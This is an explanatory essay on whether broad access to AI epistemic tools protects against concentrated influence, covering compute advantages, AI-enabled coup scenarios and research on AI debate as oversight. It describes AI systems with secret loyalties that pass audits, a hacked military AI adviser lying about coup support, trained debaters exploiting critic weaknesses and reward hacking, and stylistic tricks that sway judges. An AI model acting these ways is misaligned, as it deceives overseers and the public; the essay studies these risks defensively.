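# Broad access to AI epistemic tools: when it protects against concentrated influence, and when compute or structural advantages defeat it

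## What are AI epistemic tools, and what does it mean to distribute access to them?

An AI epistemic tool is an AI system or service that people use to find out what is true or to shape what others believe ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief). Examples include a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine, a program that estimates the chance of a recession, a browser extension that marks misleading sentences, and a bot that argues with voters on a candidate's behalf.

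Tools like these could give a lot of influence to whoever has the best ones. One proposal for preventing that is to distribute access, which means making the tools available to many people and institutions so that no company, state or faction has them to itself. "Access" can mean anything from a chat window to a data centre, and the amount of protection depends on which kind people get.

Alvarado's *AI as an Epistemic Technology* gives a narrower, philosophical definition. Epistemic technologies are those designed for inquiry that work on epistemic content, such as data, through operations such as prediction and analysis. A tool that gets things wrong still counts. This matters for influence because a forecaster with a poor record can sway a minister as easily as a good one. But the definition would leave out a chatbot that a campaign builds to win votes, since it does not serve inquiry,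 and so would miss much of the problem.

### Four kinds of tool, often one model

AI research assistants search for sources, read long documents and answer questions about them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle rapid AI progress, imagines in a 2026 article that anyone facing a high-stakes decision could get an automated deep briefing. Much of the value of these assistants comes from clerical work that people could do themselves but rarely have time for, such as comparing every clause of a new law with the one it replaces.

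Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), on tools for strategic awareness, describes "ambient superforecasting", in which a person types a question about the future, as into a search engine, and gets a probability estimate as good as one from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting events. Another sketch, "scenario planning on tap", would let people explore the likely results of different courses of action. A government could use either tool to plan a policy, and an opposition party could use the same tool to predict what the government will do next.

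Claim-checking and source-tracing tools help people decide what to trust. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), on collective epistemics (how a society shares and processes information), set out five possible technologies, which Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* summarises:

- Community notes for everything would attach context to misleading content anywhere on the internet, using notes that a large proportion of readers find helpful.
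- Rhetoric highlighting would flag sentences that persuade but mislead, or that misrepresent the work they cite.
- Reliability tracking would show a speaker's past record on a topic, with a health warning where the record is bad.
- Epistemic virtue evals would test AI systems themselves for bias, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A "pedantic mode" would also keep a system from making statements that are even ambiguously misleading.
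- Provenance tracing would show where a claim or a figure came from and how robust it is.

These are designs, and Forethought concedes that they are overly specific. The hope is that people will gain more from being honest once others can easily see who is trustworthy.

Persuasive chatbots try to change what a person believes or does. They can write propaganda tailored to each reader. Forethought also describes a subtler form, in which a model that people talk to for hours, such as an AI companion, slightly favors one view. This could reach far more people than human persuaders can talk to one by one. It is also harder to counter than a leaflet, because users may not realize they are being persuaded.

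A single language model can fill all four roles. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that large language models already curate the information people receive, often replace traditional search, and give both personal and highly specialised advice. The roles differ mostly in the instruction the model receives and the data and software around it. For example, the model is a research assistant when someone gives it the text of a parliamentary bill and asks what would change, and a forecaster when someone asks for the odds that the bill will pass. It is a claim-checker when a user pastes in the minister's speech and asks which statements the bill's text supports, and a persuasive chatbot when a campaign supplies a voter's profile and asks for the argument most likely to win that voter over.

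A supplier that wants to distribute only the benign tools can run the model on its own servers and refuse requests for propaganda as reliably as its safeguards allow. If it lets people download the model instead, it cannot count on those refusals because users can alter their copies, so broad access to a tool for checking claims also becomes broad access to a tool for producing propaganda.

The roles overlap in honest use as well. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), distinguishes AI's role in producing knowledge through original research from its role in communicating with people and answering their questions. A research assistant usually does both. Finnveden suggests different norms for each role. For knowledge production, he suggests openness about methods and many institutions, of different political leanings, that can verify whether those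 methods are trustworthy. For communication, he suggests independent evaluators who publish reports on how truthful AI systems are, and perhaps a law against paying a developer to make its AI more favourable to the payer.

### How suppliers make and run a model

Three technical terms recur in arguments about who gains from these tools.

Training compute is the computing power a developer uses to train a model. During training, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", until the model predicts its training data well. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, advanced systems require tens of thousands of highly advanced chips, which few organisations can afford and none can use inconspicuously. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*,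 by Pilz, Heim and Brown, explains that cheaper hardware and better algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. More actors can then reach that level (the "access effect"), but those already spending heavily can also reach higher performance (the "performance effect"). On their own, these advances therefore tend to spread older capabilities without closing the gap at the frontier, the level of the most capable models in existence.

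Post-training is further training that shapes how a trained model behaves. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, or rewards it for answers that score well, until it follows instructions, declines certain requests and adopts a certain manner. The developer's choices about candour and political balance are largely built in at this stage, and its interests can also influence the model here. Forethought finds it easy to imagine a company using something like its own profits as a training signal without recognising how that might bias what the model tells people.

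Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. A user with a larger budget can have the model reason for longer, make many attempts at the same problem or work in thousands of copies at once, so two users with identical models may get very different amounts of work out of them. Inference compute can also be used to make better tools. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a future in which a large compute budget buys a large amount of automated research and development, including the design of epistemic tools. The actors with the most money may then be the ones who build the best tools.

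### Five meanings of access

Suppose a government publishes a 700-page bill that moves powers from local councils to one ministry, and a newspaper with a small political desk wants to know what the bill does. The government and the newspaper subscribe to the same AI research assistant from a private company. Saying that they have "the same tool" still leaves much about their access unspecified.

The most basic kind of access is being able to use a model. Reporters at a newspaper and civil servants at a ministry can put questions to the same one. The reporters may find in an afternoon a clause exempting the ministry from audit, which three people reading without the model could have missed. The civil servants can ask which clauses the press is likely to attack. Both groups have equal access in this sense, but both depend on the supplier, which can raise its price or close an account.

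The next form of access is adaptation, which means fitting the tool to one's own purposes by connecting it to private documents or training it a little further (fine-tuning). If the supplier permits this, the newspaper can connect the assistant to its archive, and the government can connect it to tax records, court files and earlier drafts of the bill. Both have the same permission, but the government has far richer material to connect.

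Holding the weights means having a copy of the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run the model and alter it. The newspaper could then keep a leaked memo on its own machines and continue using the model after the supplier withdrew the service. Anyone else could do the same, including people who remove the safeguards, and the supplier cannot recall the copies.

Model weights are of limited use to someone who cannot afford to run them, though this constraint is easing for some purposes. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) describes how capabilities that once required frontier systems have spread to models that need few resources. Puri credits model compression, including quantization (storing the parameters less precisely), and agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. A newsroom with one good computer may get real help from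 such a model, but it still could not afford to run a very large one thousands of times.

That budget, the compute to run a tool at scale, is also a kind of access. The newspaper might ask its assistant a few dozen questions a day. The ministry could spend a weekend generating thousands of versions of the audit clause, give each to a copy of the assistant with the instructions a reporter would use, and keep the wording that the copy fails to flag. Both sides would still have equal use of the same model. A policy can also allocate compute separately from models, because chips are physical goods that, as GovAI notes, can be given to particular actors or taken away from them. A public body could in principle grant computing time to newspapers or universities.

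Finally, someone decides how the tool behaves for everyone who uses it, which is strictly speaking control rather than access. In the example, the supplier has this control, through post-training and through standing instructions that users may never see. If the ministry could order or persuade the supplier to have the assistant describe the bill in gentler terms, the reporters would read gentler summaries, and so would readers who asked the assistant whether the newspaper's story was fair. Broad use would then extend the ministry's influence. Forethought argues that influencing many AI systems at once could be much easier than influencing many people or organisations. Holding the weights partly protects the newspaper, because later changes to the supplier's service do not affect its own copy. Its readers do not get this protection, and the copy keeps any slant that was in the weights when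 the newspaper downloaded them.

A free subscription for every citizen would equalise use of AI epistemic tools but might change nothing else. A grant of computing time would instead narrow the gap in computing power. Publishing a model's weights would reduce the supplier's control over it, but would also weaken its safeguards.

### The antidote question

The question of when broad access is enough to protect against concentrated influence comes from a short comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. The thread follows a post about *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), a Forethought article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oliver Sourbut and Lizka. It is about which large changes AI will bring first. On one possible path, "epistemics first", AI becomes part of the infrastructure through which people find information, make decisions and coordinate, before anyone builds far more powerful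 autonomous systems. Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors think this could leave the world much better at handling later challenges, but they warn that AI systems inside platforms and institutions could also manipulate or mislead people.

A reader replied with a different worry, that governments may well get such tools before the public does, and that one with authoritarian leanings could use its superior strategic insight to make its hold on power permanent. It could do this without misleading anyone, and the public might never learn that the tool existed. If that is right, giving every household a claim-checker would not be enough, since a government that plans in private makes no public claim to check. Lizka agreed that the outcome depends not only on designing the right kind of application but also on who gets access to the tools and who adopts them.

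Another commenter then argued that whether broad access helps depends on how far a tool can "act as antidote to its own (or related) misuse", and how much effort, attention and compute that takes. If the antidote works, ensuring somewhat distributed access already helps. But advantages in compute or structure could make misuse harder to block, in which case people would want to know this and develop other responses. (Structural advantages are those, other than compute, that remain under equal access, such as owning the platform.) The commenter suggested that checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising one that does not, which favours defenders as long as most proposals and activity are visible. But misdirection can hide which properties need checking. Tools that help people coordinate could also help a small group collude against outsiders, who would have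 strong reasons to resist if they could see it coming and organise in turn. The commenter called the matter confusing and offered no evidence about which effect is larger.

Finnveden had come close to the same idea in 2024. He thought it "probably great" for epistemic capabilities to become widely available quickly. If they were powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at a similar time, so that each could check the others. Timing therefore matters as well as breadth, because an opposition party that gets a tool two years after the government may get it after the important decisions have been made. There is some tension in his position, however. He expects frontier AI companies and governments to have a big advantage in developing these tools, because they have the best models and algorithms, and he wants to impress them early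 so that they invest. That investment could improve their decisions but also widen their lead.

By 2026 the emphasis had shifted towards inequality. In its article that year, Forethought expects unequal access to compute and the best AI systems, and says this favours abuse. It describes a bad future in which companies and nations with plenty of compute easily distract the public and outmanoeuvre those who try to hold them to account. Early tools that win people's trust may also be hard to replace with better ones. Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes depend more on improving everyone's reasoning or on improving that of the clearest thinkers. Distribution serves the first aim more directly. In its piece on automated tool-building, Forethought adds that even very good tools do nothing if nobody uses them, so availability alone is a weak measure of success.

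Whether distributing access protects against concentrated influence therefore depends on several conditions:

1. Enough of the people and institutions that receive the tools are independent of the most powerful actors, and use the tools to check on them.
2. The tools can expose or undo the harm that the same tools do in hostile hands, for an amount of effort and attention that defenders can spare.
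3. Defenders can hold their own without matching an attacker's spending on compute.
4. Past some affordable level, more compute adds little persuasive power.
5. Past some affordable level, more compute adds little to the quality of research and forecasts.
6. Ownership of platforms, private data, legal authority and control over a tool's behaviour do not cancel what equal access gives.
7. Releases reach defenders in time, and the harm from releases that nobody can reverse stays within what defenders can manage.

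## Why might broad access protect against concentrated influence?

The argument for broad access extends the idea behind checks and balances, that people with power behave better when others can see what they are doing and can stop them. AI could weaken those checks by letting one side understand events and plan much better than everyone else. Giving the others the same tools might restore those checks.

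Suppose a president wants to stay in office past his constitutional limit, and only his staff can use an AI strategist that is better than any human adviser. He could ask it for a series of steps that are each lawful and unremarkable on their own, such as a lower retirement age for judges, a new funding formula for the electoral commission and a broader legal definition of an emergency. An AI forecaster could estimate which steps would provoke street protests, and an AI persuader could write a different justification for each audience. The opposition's lawyers might not see how the steps fit together until the president had already appointed the judges who would hear their case.

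Now suppose the opposition, the newspapers and the courts have the same tools. The opposition can ask what a president who wanted to stay in power might do next, and the answer may include the retirement law before he proposes it. Reporters can explain to readers what a pensions measure has to do with the electoral commission. Opponents can then plan a legal challenge, look for allies in the president's own party and prepare for an election. Any of this can fail, because predicting a move doesn't prove that the president intends it, readers may not believe the story, and a legal challenge needs a court that is still independent. The tools give opponents earlier warning and better plans, but stopping the president still depends on institutions that already have the power to do it.

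The argument applies less well to persuasive chatbots than to forecasting and strategy tools. A rival's persuasive chatbot gives the other side better arguments but doesn't uncover anything. Whether better arguments are enough to protect against concentrated influence depends on whether exposing a misleading argument is easier than making one.

Existing institutions may also be too slow without AI tools. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought said that today's checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed and might not carry over to AI speed. A leader with a vast AI workforce might finish in a week what a legislative committee would take months to investigate. Hadshar wants the legislature, the judiciary and investigative journalists, as well as the executive, to have frontier AI.

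Finnveden, writing for Forethought, wanted companies, governments and opposition parties to have AI epistemic tools at a similar time. These groups have different reasons to watch one another. The companies have the best models, the government has legal authority over the companies, and the opposition gains from exposing wrongdoing by either. This check needs only a few well-placed recipients, so it is easier to arrange than universal use, but it protects the public only while those recipients remain rivals.

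Finnveden also suggests how recipients could come to trust the tools' answers. Organisations with different political affiliations could each train a truth-seeking AI and check whether the answers converge. Early demonstrations might also help by alerting other actors to the advantage AI companies are about to have, which would push them to demand transparency. But he can just as easily imagine the companies using their systems almost entirely for technical research, which would leave few good epistemic tools to distribute.

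### Exclusive access as a route to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, applies the argument to the most extreme case, in which one person or a small group seizes control of a state. The paper concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, weapons development and cyber offence, and it describes such AI as far beyond the systems of April 2025. It identifies three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which pass security tests and later serve the developer against the state. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Sharing access mainly addresses the third danger. It also helps against secret loyalties,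 which auditors may be unable to find if their AI is much weaker than the developer's.

Davidson and his coauthors think exclusive access is a realistic prospect even though several companies now compete. Rising training costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, the first company to automate AI research could pull away from the rest, or a government could merge the projects on national security grounds. Inside a company, executives could demand unmonitored access for themselves while AI replaces the researchers who would have used the same models. Competition may prove more durable. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the possibility that power stays distributed by default among the arguments against working on the problem. But companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them,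 and if progress accelerates, a few months could be a very large gap even without a monopoly.

In one scenario, a head of state centralises AI development and keeps personal access to superhuman political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslides and he prosecutes opponents selectively. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and dissolves the legislature. Shared access would help most in the early stages, when the opposition could run a campaign as good as his and independent investigators could question who was behind the attack. It would help less by the end, because few institutions could still act on anyone's analysis.

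Sharing every AI capability with everyone would create other dangers, since terrorists could use an AI weapons designer too. The risk that someone misuses a dangerous capability grows with the number of people who have it, but the risk of a coup is greatest when only one actor has it. Withholding the capability from everyone is safe only if nobody can bypass the safeguards, because anyone who did would be the only one with access. Forethought's coup report therefore recommends different recipients and limits for different capabilities.

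| Capability | Who should have it | Limits for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and autonomous weapons | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing development and use | No private work on weapons that could enable a coup without government supervision; no one person in command of too many autonomous weapons |
| Cyber | People securing critical systems first, especially in AI projects and the military; others later | Several parties monitor defensive use, so that nobody secretly exploits a flaw instead of fixing it |
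| AI research and development | Employees from several teams, auditors, and evaluators such as AI safety institutes | Developers log and review risky work; projects using a lot of compute could need more people's approval |
| Strategy, forecasting, persuasion and general intellectual work | The public where possible; otherwise a wide set of trusted parties | Rules against partisan use in government; several parties monitor use if access stays narrow |

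The parties trusted with AI capabilities for strategy include the AI project's board and many of its employees; auditors and regulators; the executive and the legislature, including members of several political parties; officials from trusted foreign governments and international organisations; and journalists, civil society groups and academics. They should get the same level of access as the head of state and the project's executives. Otherwise, a developer could give journalists last year's model and claim to have shared the capability. If a developer does not share a capability, these parties should at least be able to monitor its use.

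Epistemic tools are therefore among the capabilities the authors are most willing to share. They think sharing these capabilities widely is unlikely to have catastrophic consequences. Their main exception is extremely powerful persuasion, which might be destabilising if everyone had it.

The paper acknowledges that a leader set on taking power could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing information and authority they already have. Some leaders might also try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, for instance after an unrestricted AI adviser pointed out that a coup was the best way to achieve their aims. The point about resistance is the most relevant to broad access, because people who already use a tool have a reason to defend their access to it.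 This means that sharing has to begin well before a crisis.

### Information control in past coups and democratic decline

The coup scenarios are invented, so the closest evidence comes from earlier seizures of power. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a short note on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on this history. Its author wrote it in half an hour as a deliberately one-sided case, expecting others to argue the opposite. The author uses "epistemic interventions" to mean tools like those in Forethought's design sketches. Control of information has played a significant role in coups and in backsliding, where an elected leader gradually removes checks on his own power, so the author expects it to matter again. AI could make it matter more because it could greatly improve how well people reason, and because good and bad reasoning may each reinforce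 themselves.

The note's discussion of coups relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a coup as a coordination game. Davidson explained the theory in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. Soldiers do not want a bloodbath, so each wants to be on the winning side and judges the likely winner by what the others seem to be doing. The plotters seize a radio station and announce, without exaggerating too much, that senior generals support them and the old government has fallen. If nobody contradicts them, the claim can become true as one unit after another joins what it believes is the majority. Plotters may also gather the senior officers in a room and declare that everyone present has agreed, and nobody objects.

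A small minority can win this way. Forethought's coup report mentions that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981.

Singh's theory supports the claim that information matters in coups, but the note is mostly about people understanding their own interests, whereas the outcome of a military coup depends on what officers believe about other officers. A colonel who hates the plotters may still stand aside if he thinks every other colonel has joined them. A tool that authenticates broadcasts or traces a rumour to its source could help him quickly find out whether they have, provided he has it before the night of the coup and the network stays up.

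Independent suppliers would also help. In another scenario from the coup report, most military personnel use the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and is already settled. Officers who consulted a different system might have received a different answer.

Scholars disagree about what erodes first in democratic backsliding, as the note's author acknowledges. The note cites Boese and colleagues, who find that freedom of expression and civil society freedoms usually decline first. In Levitsky and Ziblatt's *How Democracies Die* (2018), leaders first capture the courts and law enforcement, then hamper the opposition, then change the constitution and the electoral system. Sato and colleagues find that leaders undermine the separation of powers first, media freedom and freedom of speech next, and elections last.

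The order in which leaders attack speech and the courts affects how much good better information could do. If they attack speech first, people get a visible warning while the courts still work. If they start with the courts, the public has to understand why a change to judicial appointments matters, which an AI research assistant could explain. By the time censorship begins, the courts may be unable to act on what people have learned.

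The leaders' efforts to restrict speech suggest that they saw it as a threat, but none of these patterns shows that better information would have stopped them. Some citizens may have understood what was happening and supported it, and others may have opposed it but had no means of resisting.

*Epistemic interventions* also cites Riedl and colleagues, who distinguish several ways a democracy can backslide. A strong party can capture the legislature, as in India, Turkey and Hungary. A populist president can override other institutions by appealing directly to voters, as in Venezuela. The executive can grab power where opposition parties and institutions are weak, as in Tunisia and Brazil. Elites can collude where parties and civil society are weak, as in Indonesia and Guatemala. The first two require a majority, and *Epistemic interventions* argues that this would be hard to win if everyone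 correctly understood their own interests, unless concentrated power really did benefit most people.

That leaves executive power grabs and elite collusion, which can succeed without a majority. Even where a leader needs votes, voters' understanding of what he is doing may not be enough to stop him. A voter can see that a president is weakening the courts and still vote for him because he promises lower taxes.

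The note also claims that courts and legislatures respond to public opinion. It argues that Congress would be more likely to vote itself more money if everyone could see that this was in their interests, and that judges would be more likely to resist an executive power grab if everyone could see it was one. The note cites no research for this, and the claim fits poorly with Levitsky and Ziblatt's sequence, because judges whom a leader has chosen for their loyalty have less reason to care what the public thinks. Davidson described the same process on AXRP, saying that a head of state carrying out an executive coup fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Informed public opinion is therefore most useful before the leader makes those appointments.

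### What could defeat the argument

An actor may be strong enough to ignore what everyone else knows. *Epistemic interventions* concedes that a sufficiently powerful executive could present an unpopular move as a fait accompli. In the past, even soldiers who had seized a government needed the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson gave the example of a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government after dissatisfaction spread. AI that could replace officials, workers and soldiers would remove much of society's leverage.

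The note's reply is to ask why people had failed to see the move coming and organise against it. Hadshar gave Qureshi several possible answers. Events could outpace institutions, and companies and governments may hide their AI capabilities and private deals. War or unemployment could distract everyone. Huge returns to capital could make many of today's elites rich enough not to object. Elections might continue, but with biased AI systems helping parties pick the candidates and unemployed voters choosing whoever offers the best handouts. Epistemic tools could help with the secrecy and some of the distraction, but not with people who know what is happening and have decided to take the money. The reply holds only while those in power still need other people's cooperation.

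Many people may not want accurate beliefs. Finnveden accepts that political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe today and will not disappear by themselves. But he thinks people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear enough. They may also be more willing to invest in a new method before they know what it will conclude. A party that believes in its own economic policy will expect a good forecaster to agree with it, and may turn against the forecaster once it disagrees. This favours introducing the tools early, before any party has a reason to oppose them. Hadshar adds that the pace of events may force people to filter information with AI. People would then use AI tools, but they could still pick ones that flatter them.

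Some of the benefits depend on nearly everyone taking part. A politician has little to fear from a tool that tracks his reliability if hardly any voters look at it. According to the note, much of the benefit to society from reliability tracking, rhetoric highlighting and provenance tracing comes from widespread trust and use, but other gains need only a few users. A journalist can use AI to search public sources for evidence of wrongdoing, and readers benefit without using any tool themselves. Lawyers, economists and academics could give better advice, and a handful of decision-makers could use an AI that prompts them to reconsider rash choices. Hadshar likewise suspects that narrower groups, such as journalists and the Supreme Court, are probably more important checks on concentrated power than the public as a whole.

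This makes the proposal much easier to carry out, but it brings back part of the original problem. If a few influential people with good forecasts can do much good, they can also do much harm, and the note acknowledges this worry about forecasting and scenario planning. Narrow access protects against concentrated influence only when the people who have it are on different sides.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools for reaching agreements. One hope is that larger groups could use them to avoid exploitation by a small few, but small groups such as price-fixers, crime rings and coup plotters could also use them to work together against everyone else, especially if the tools keep negotiations confidential. Forethought expects that developing some versions faster would be beneficial on balance, though this depends heavily on how developers build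 them.

The main reply, from the comment thread on the antidote question, is that outsiders who see such a group coming have good reason to organise against it. Easier coordination might also help a million citizens more than a dozen plotters, who can already meet in a room. Singh's theory suggests an exception. Officers planning a coup have to find out who would join them without giving themselves away, and a confidential tool that revealed each officer's support only once enough others had committed would let them do that. Loyal officers could use the same tool to discover that they were the majority, but only if they knew they needed to. A forecaster might warn them that a coup was becoming likely, but they would still have to find out who was involved, and the tool's confidentiality would make that harder.

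## When can a tool counter its own misuse?

Checking a proposal or an argument often takes much less work than producing one. Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, while checking a finished grid takes a minute or two. Similarly, a ministry may need thousands of drafts to hide an audit exemption in a 700-page bill, while a newspaper only has to ask whether the final text weakens the audit. If most cases are like this, defenders with the same tool and far less money can still keep up.

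Current models seem to be better at checking answers than at producing them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models solved programming problems and logic puzzles, and also judged whether proposed answers were correct. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems judged 76–91% of the answers correctly. This comparison overstates the advantage of checking, because guessing gets many yes-or-no verdicts right but solves almost no programming problems.

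Even when checking is easy, it protects people only if the activity is visible and the checker knows what to look for. Private plans are hidden, but an AI research assistant may find public traces of them, for instance by comparing procurement notices with company records.

Knowing what to look for is harder, because an opponent can publish the whole text and still hide its purpose. Suppose clause 12 of the bill redefines "public body", a schedule moves the ministry's spending into a new fund, and the last page repeals an old statute that put such funds under the auditor. Together these changes exempt the spending from audit, but no clause mentions an exemption. An assistant that checks each clause separately for whether it weakens the audit may answer no every time. A better question would be which spending the auditor can no longer inspect once all the changes take effect. But someone has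 to think of that question, and the assistant has to connect three passages hundreds of pages apart.

### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Research on AI debate deals with the same difficulty. In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer before a less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker model. Researchers developed the method to supervise and train AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Its structure also fits public argument in which a persuasive chatbot makes a case, a claim-checker disputes it and a reader decides.

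*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how a good debate saves the judge work. For example, one AI writes a large change to a piece of software, and a second AI claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a shared library of code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up the version, without understanding the program.

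This works only if the critic can find the flaw. Barnes's *Debate update* (2020), which drew on experiments with human debaters, described "obfuscated arguments", in which the critic can't find it. The argument is very long, a few of its steps are wrong, and neither side knows which. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a critic who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Even a critic who is sure the conclusion is false may be able to say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge learns nothing from the objection.

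A persuader does not need to know where its own argument is flawed. A ministry could ask a model for a 300-step economic case for abolishing local councils and publish whatever came back. The opposition's economists, using the same model, might see that the conclusion cannot be right but still fail to show voters why.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a rule that shifts the burden to the advocate. The advocate breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic gives each one a probability of being true. The advocate then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that choice in the next round. If nobody can find the flaw, the critic can give low probabilities to many of the smaller claims, and the advocate will struggle to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. The honest critic needs compute comparable to the advocate's,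 which is encouraging for a defender who has the same tool but less so for one with much less compute.

The rule rejects correct arguments if small changes in the probabilities of their parts would change the conclusion. Its protection holds on average over many questions, but not for each one. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how the first version defined a stable argument.

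*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler rule with a stronger guarantee. The advocate breaks the claim into parts and says which are true. The critic then either disputes one part or objects that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the parts, and the advocate loses if that objection is correct.

In their example, both sides will accept a claim if most of the published papers on a question are correct and support it. The advocate says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, no more than half actually do, so the advocate has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, all of them among the two-thirds it cited. A critic who checks one cited paper at random has at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of finding a false statement. Ten random checks would find one about 94% of the time, whether the field has a hundred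 papers or ten thousand.

Now suppose the advocate says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One misdescribed paper would reverse the result, so the critic would have to check all 50. Under the new rule, the critic objects that the argument is fragile and wins without checking any.

The saving is larger when each disputed part breaks into further parts. Li and colleagues measure the fragility of each step with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. One pass through a debate d levels deep catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 300 passes would catch the falsehood about 99% of the time. If every claim had 99 parts, checking everything at the bottom level would take 99³ checks, or about 970,000.

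The paper also proves that any method that treats each human judgement as only a yes or no needs on the order of ρ^d judgements to have a reasonable chance of finding the flaw. Fragile arguments therefore take many judgements to check under any such method, and the only defence that takes few is to refuse them.

A court or an auditor can refuse a fragile argument, one that collapses if a single piece of evidence is wrong, because the person making it needs their approval. A newspaper has no such power, so it can't stop a government with a majority from passing a bill with a fragile case behind it. A rule against fragile arguments also disadvantages some honest critics. A story about corruption may rest on one leaked memo, and a minister could fairly call it fragile.

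Good rules also don't ensure that AI systems will learn to follow them. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested the version of debate in which the critic assigns probabilities. The systems they trained ended up exploiting the critic's weaknesses or exchanging messages that carried no information.

### How well debate helps real judges

With human judges, recent results are moderately encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer and the participant could question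 it, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

People who read a debate were still wrong about four times in ten, though their accuracy had started lower than that of people who heard one side. Groups of people did better, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted voting. AI judges gained little in most settings, and adding more of them did not significantly help. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than incorrect minorities accepted the right one. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern, which is a reason to want claim-checkers from several suppliers.

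Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge a stronger AI's answers. The stronger AI defended its answer either alone or against a critic. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a standard measure of accuracy, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge summarised its objections without checking them. For one of these judges, the share of correct verdicts that involved any independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

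Readers need a claim-checker that spots errors better than they do, and they need to follow up on what it reports. Checking was easier than producing in all five pairs, so that alone is not enough. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing, which suggests that an effective check can take little compute.

Weaker judges may need to see a reply to a critique as well as the critique itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a judge model's verdicts as the training signal for stronger models. With a deliberately weakened judge that could hardly solve the problems itself, adding a critique improved the trained model's accuracy, and letting the first debater answer the critique improved it further. But the critic could also easily sway the weakened judge, and most citizens reading about bank regulation or vaccine trials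 are in a similar position.

Letting people check only a few facts may even backfire. In a LessWrong post, *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, AI judges that could put a small number of factual questions to a reliable source failed more often than judges that couldn't, by up to 7.5 percentage points. A claim-checker that covers only a few sentences of a speech could similarly mislead readers who take those sentences as typical of the rest.

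Style can also influence judges independently of the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, add logical fallacies or lean on information from early in the debate. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The experiment was too small to show which technique mattered. The researchers also kept only speeches that swayed at least one of six AI models standing in for readers, so unselected rewrites would probably have less effect. But a propagandist with the same models could select speeches in the same way.

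### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

People usually meet a misleading argument alone and hear the answer later or never, unlike judges in a debate, who hear both sides at once. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, come closest to testing whether the same kind of tool that misled people can undo the harm. They ran four online experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes, and participants rated their belief again.

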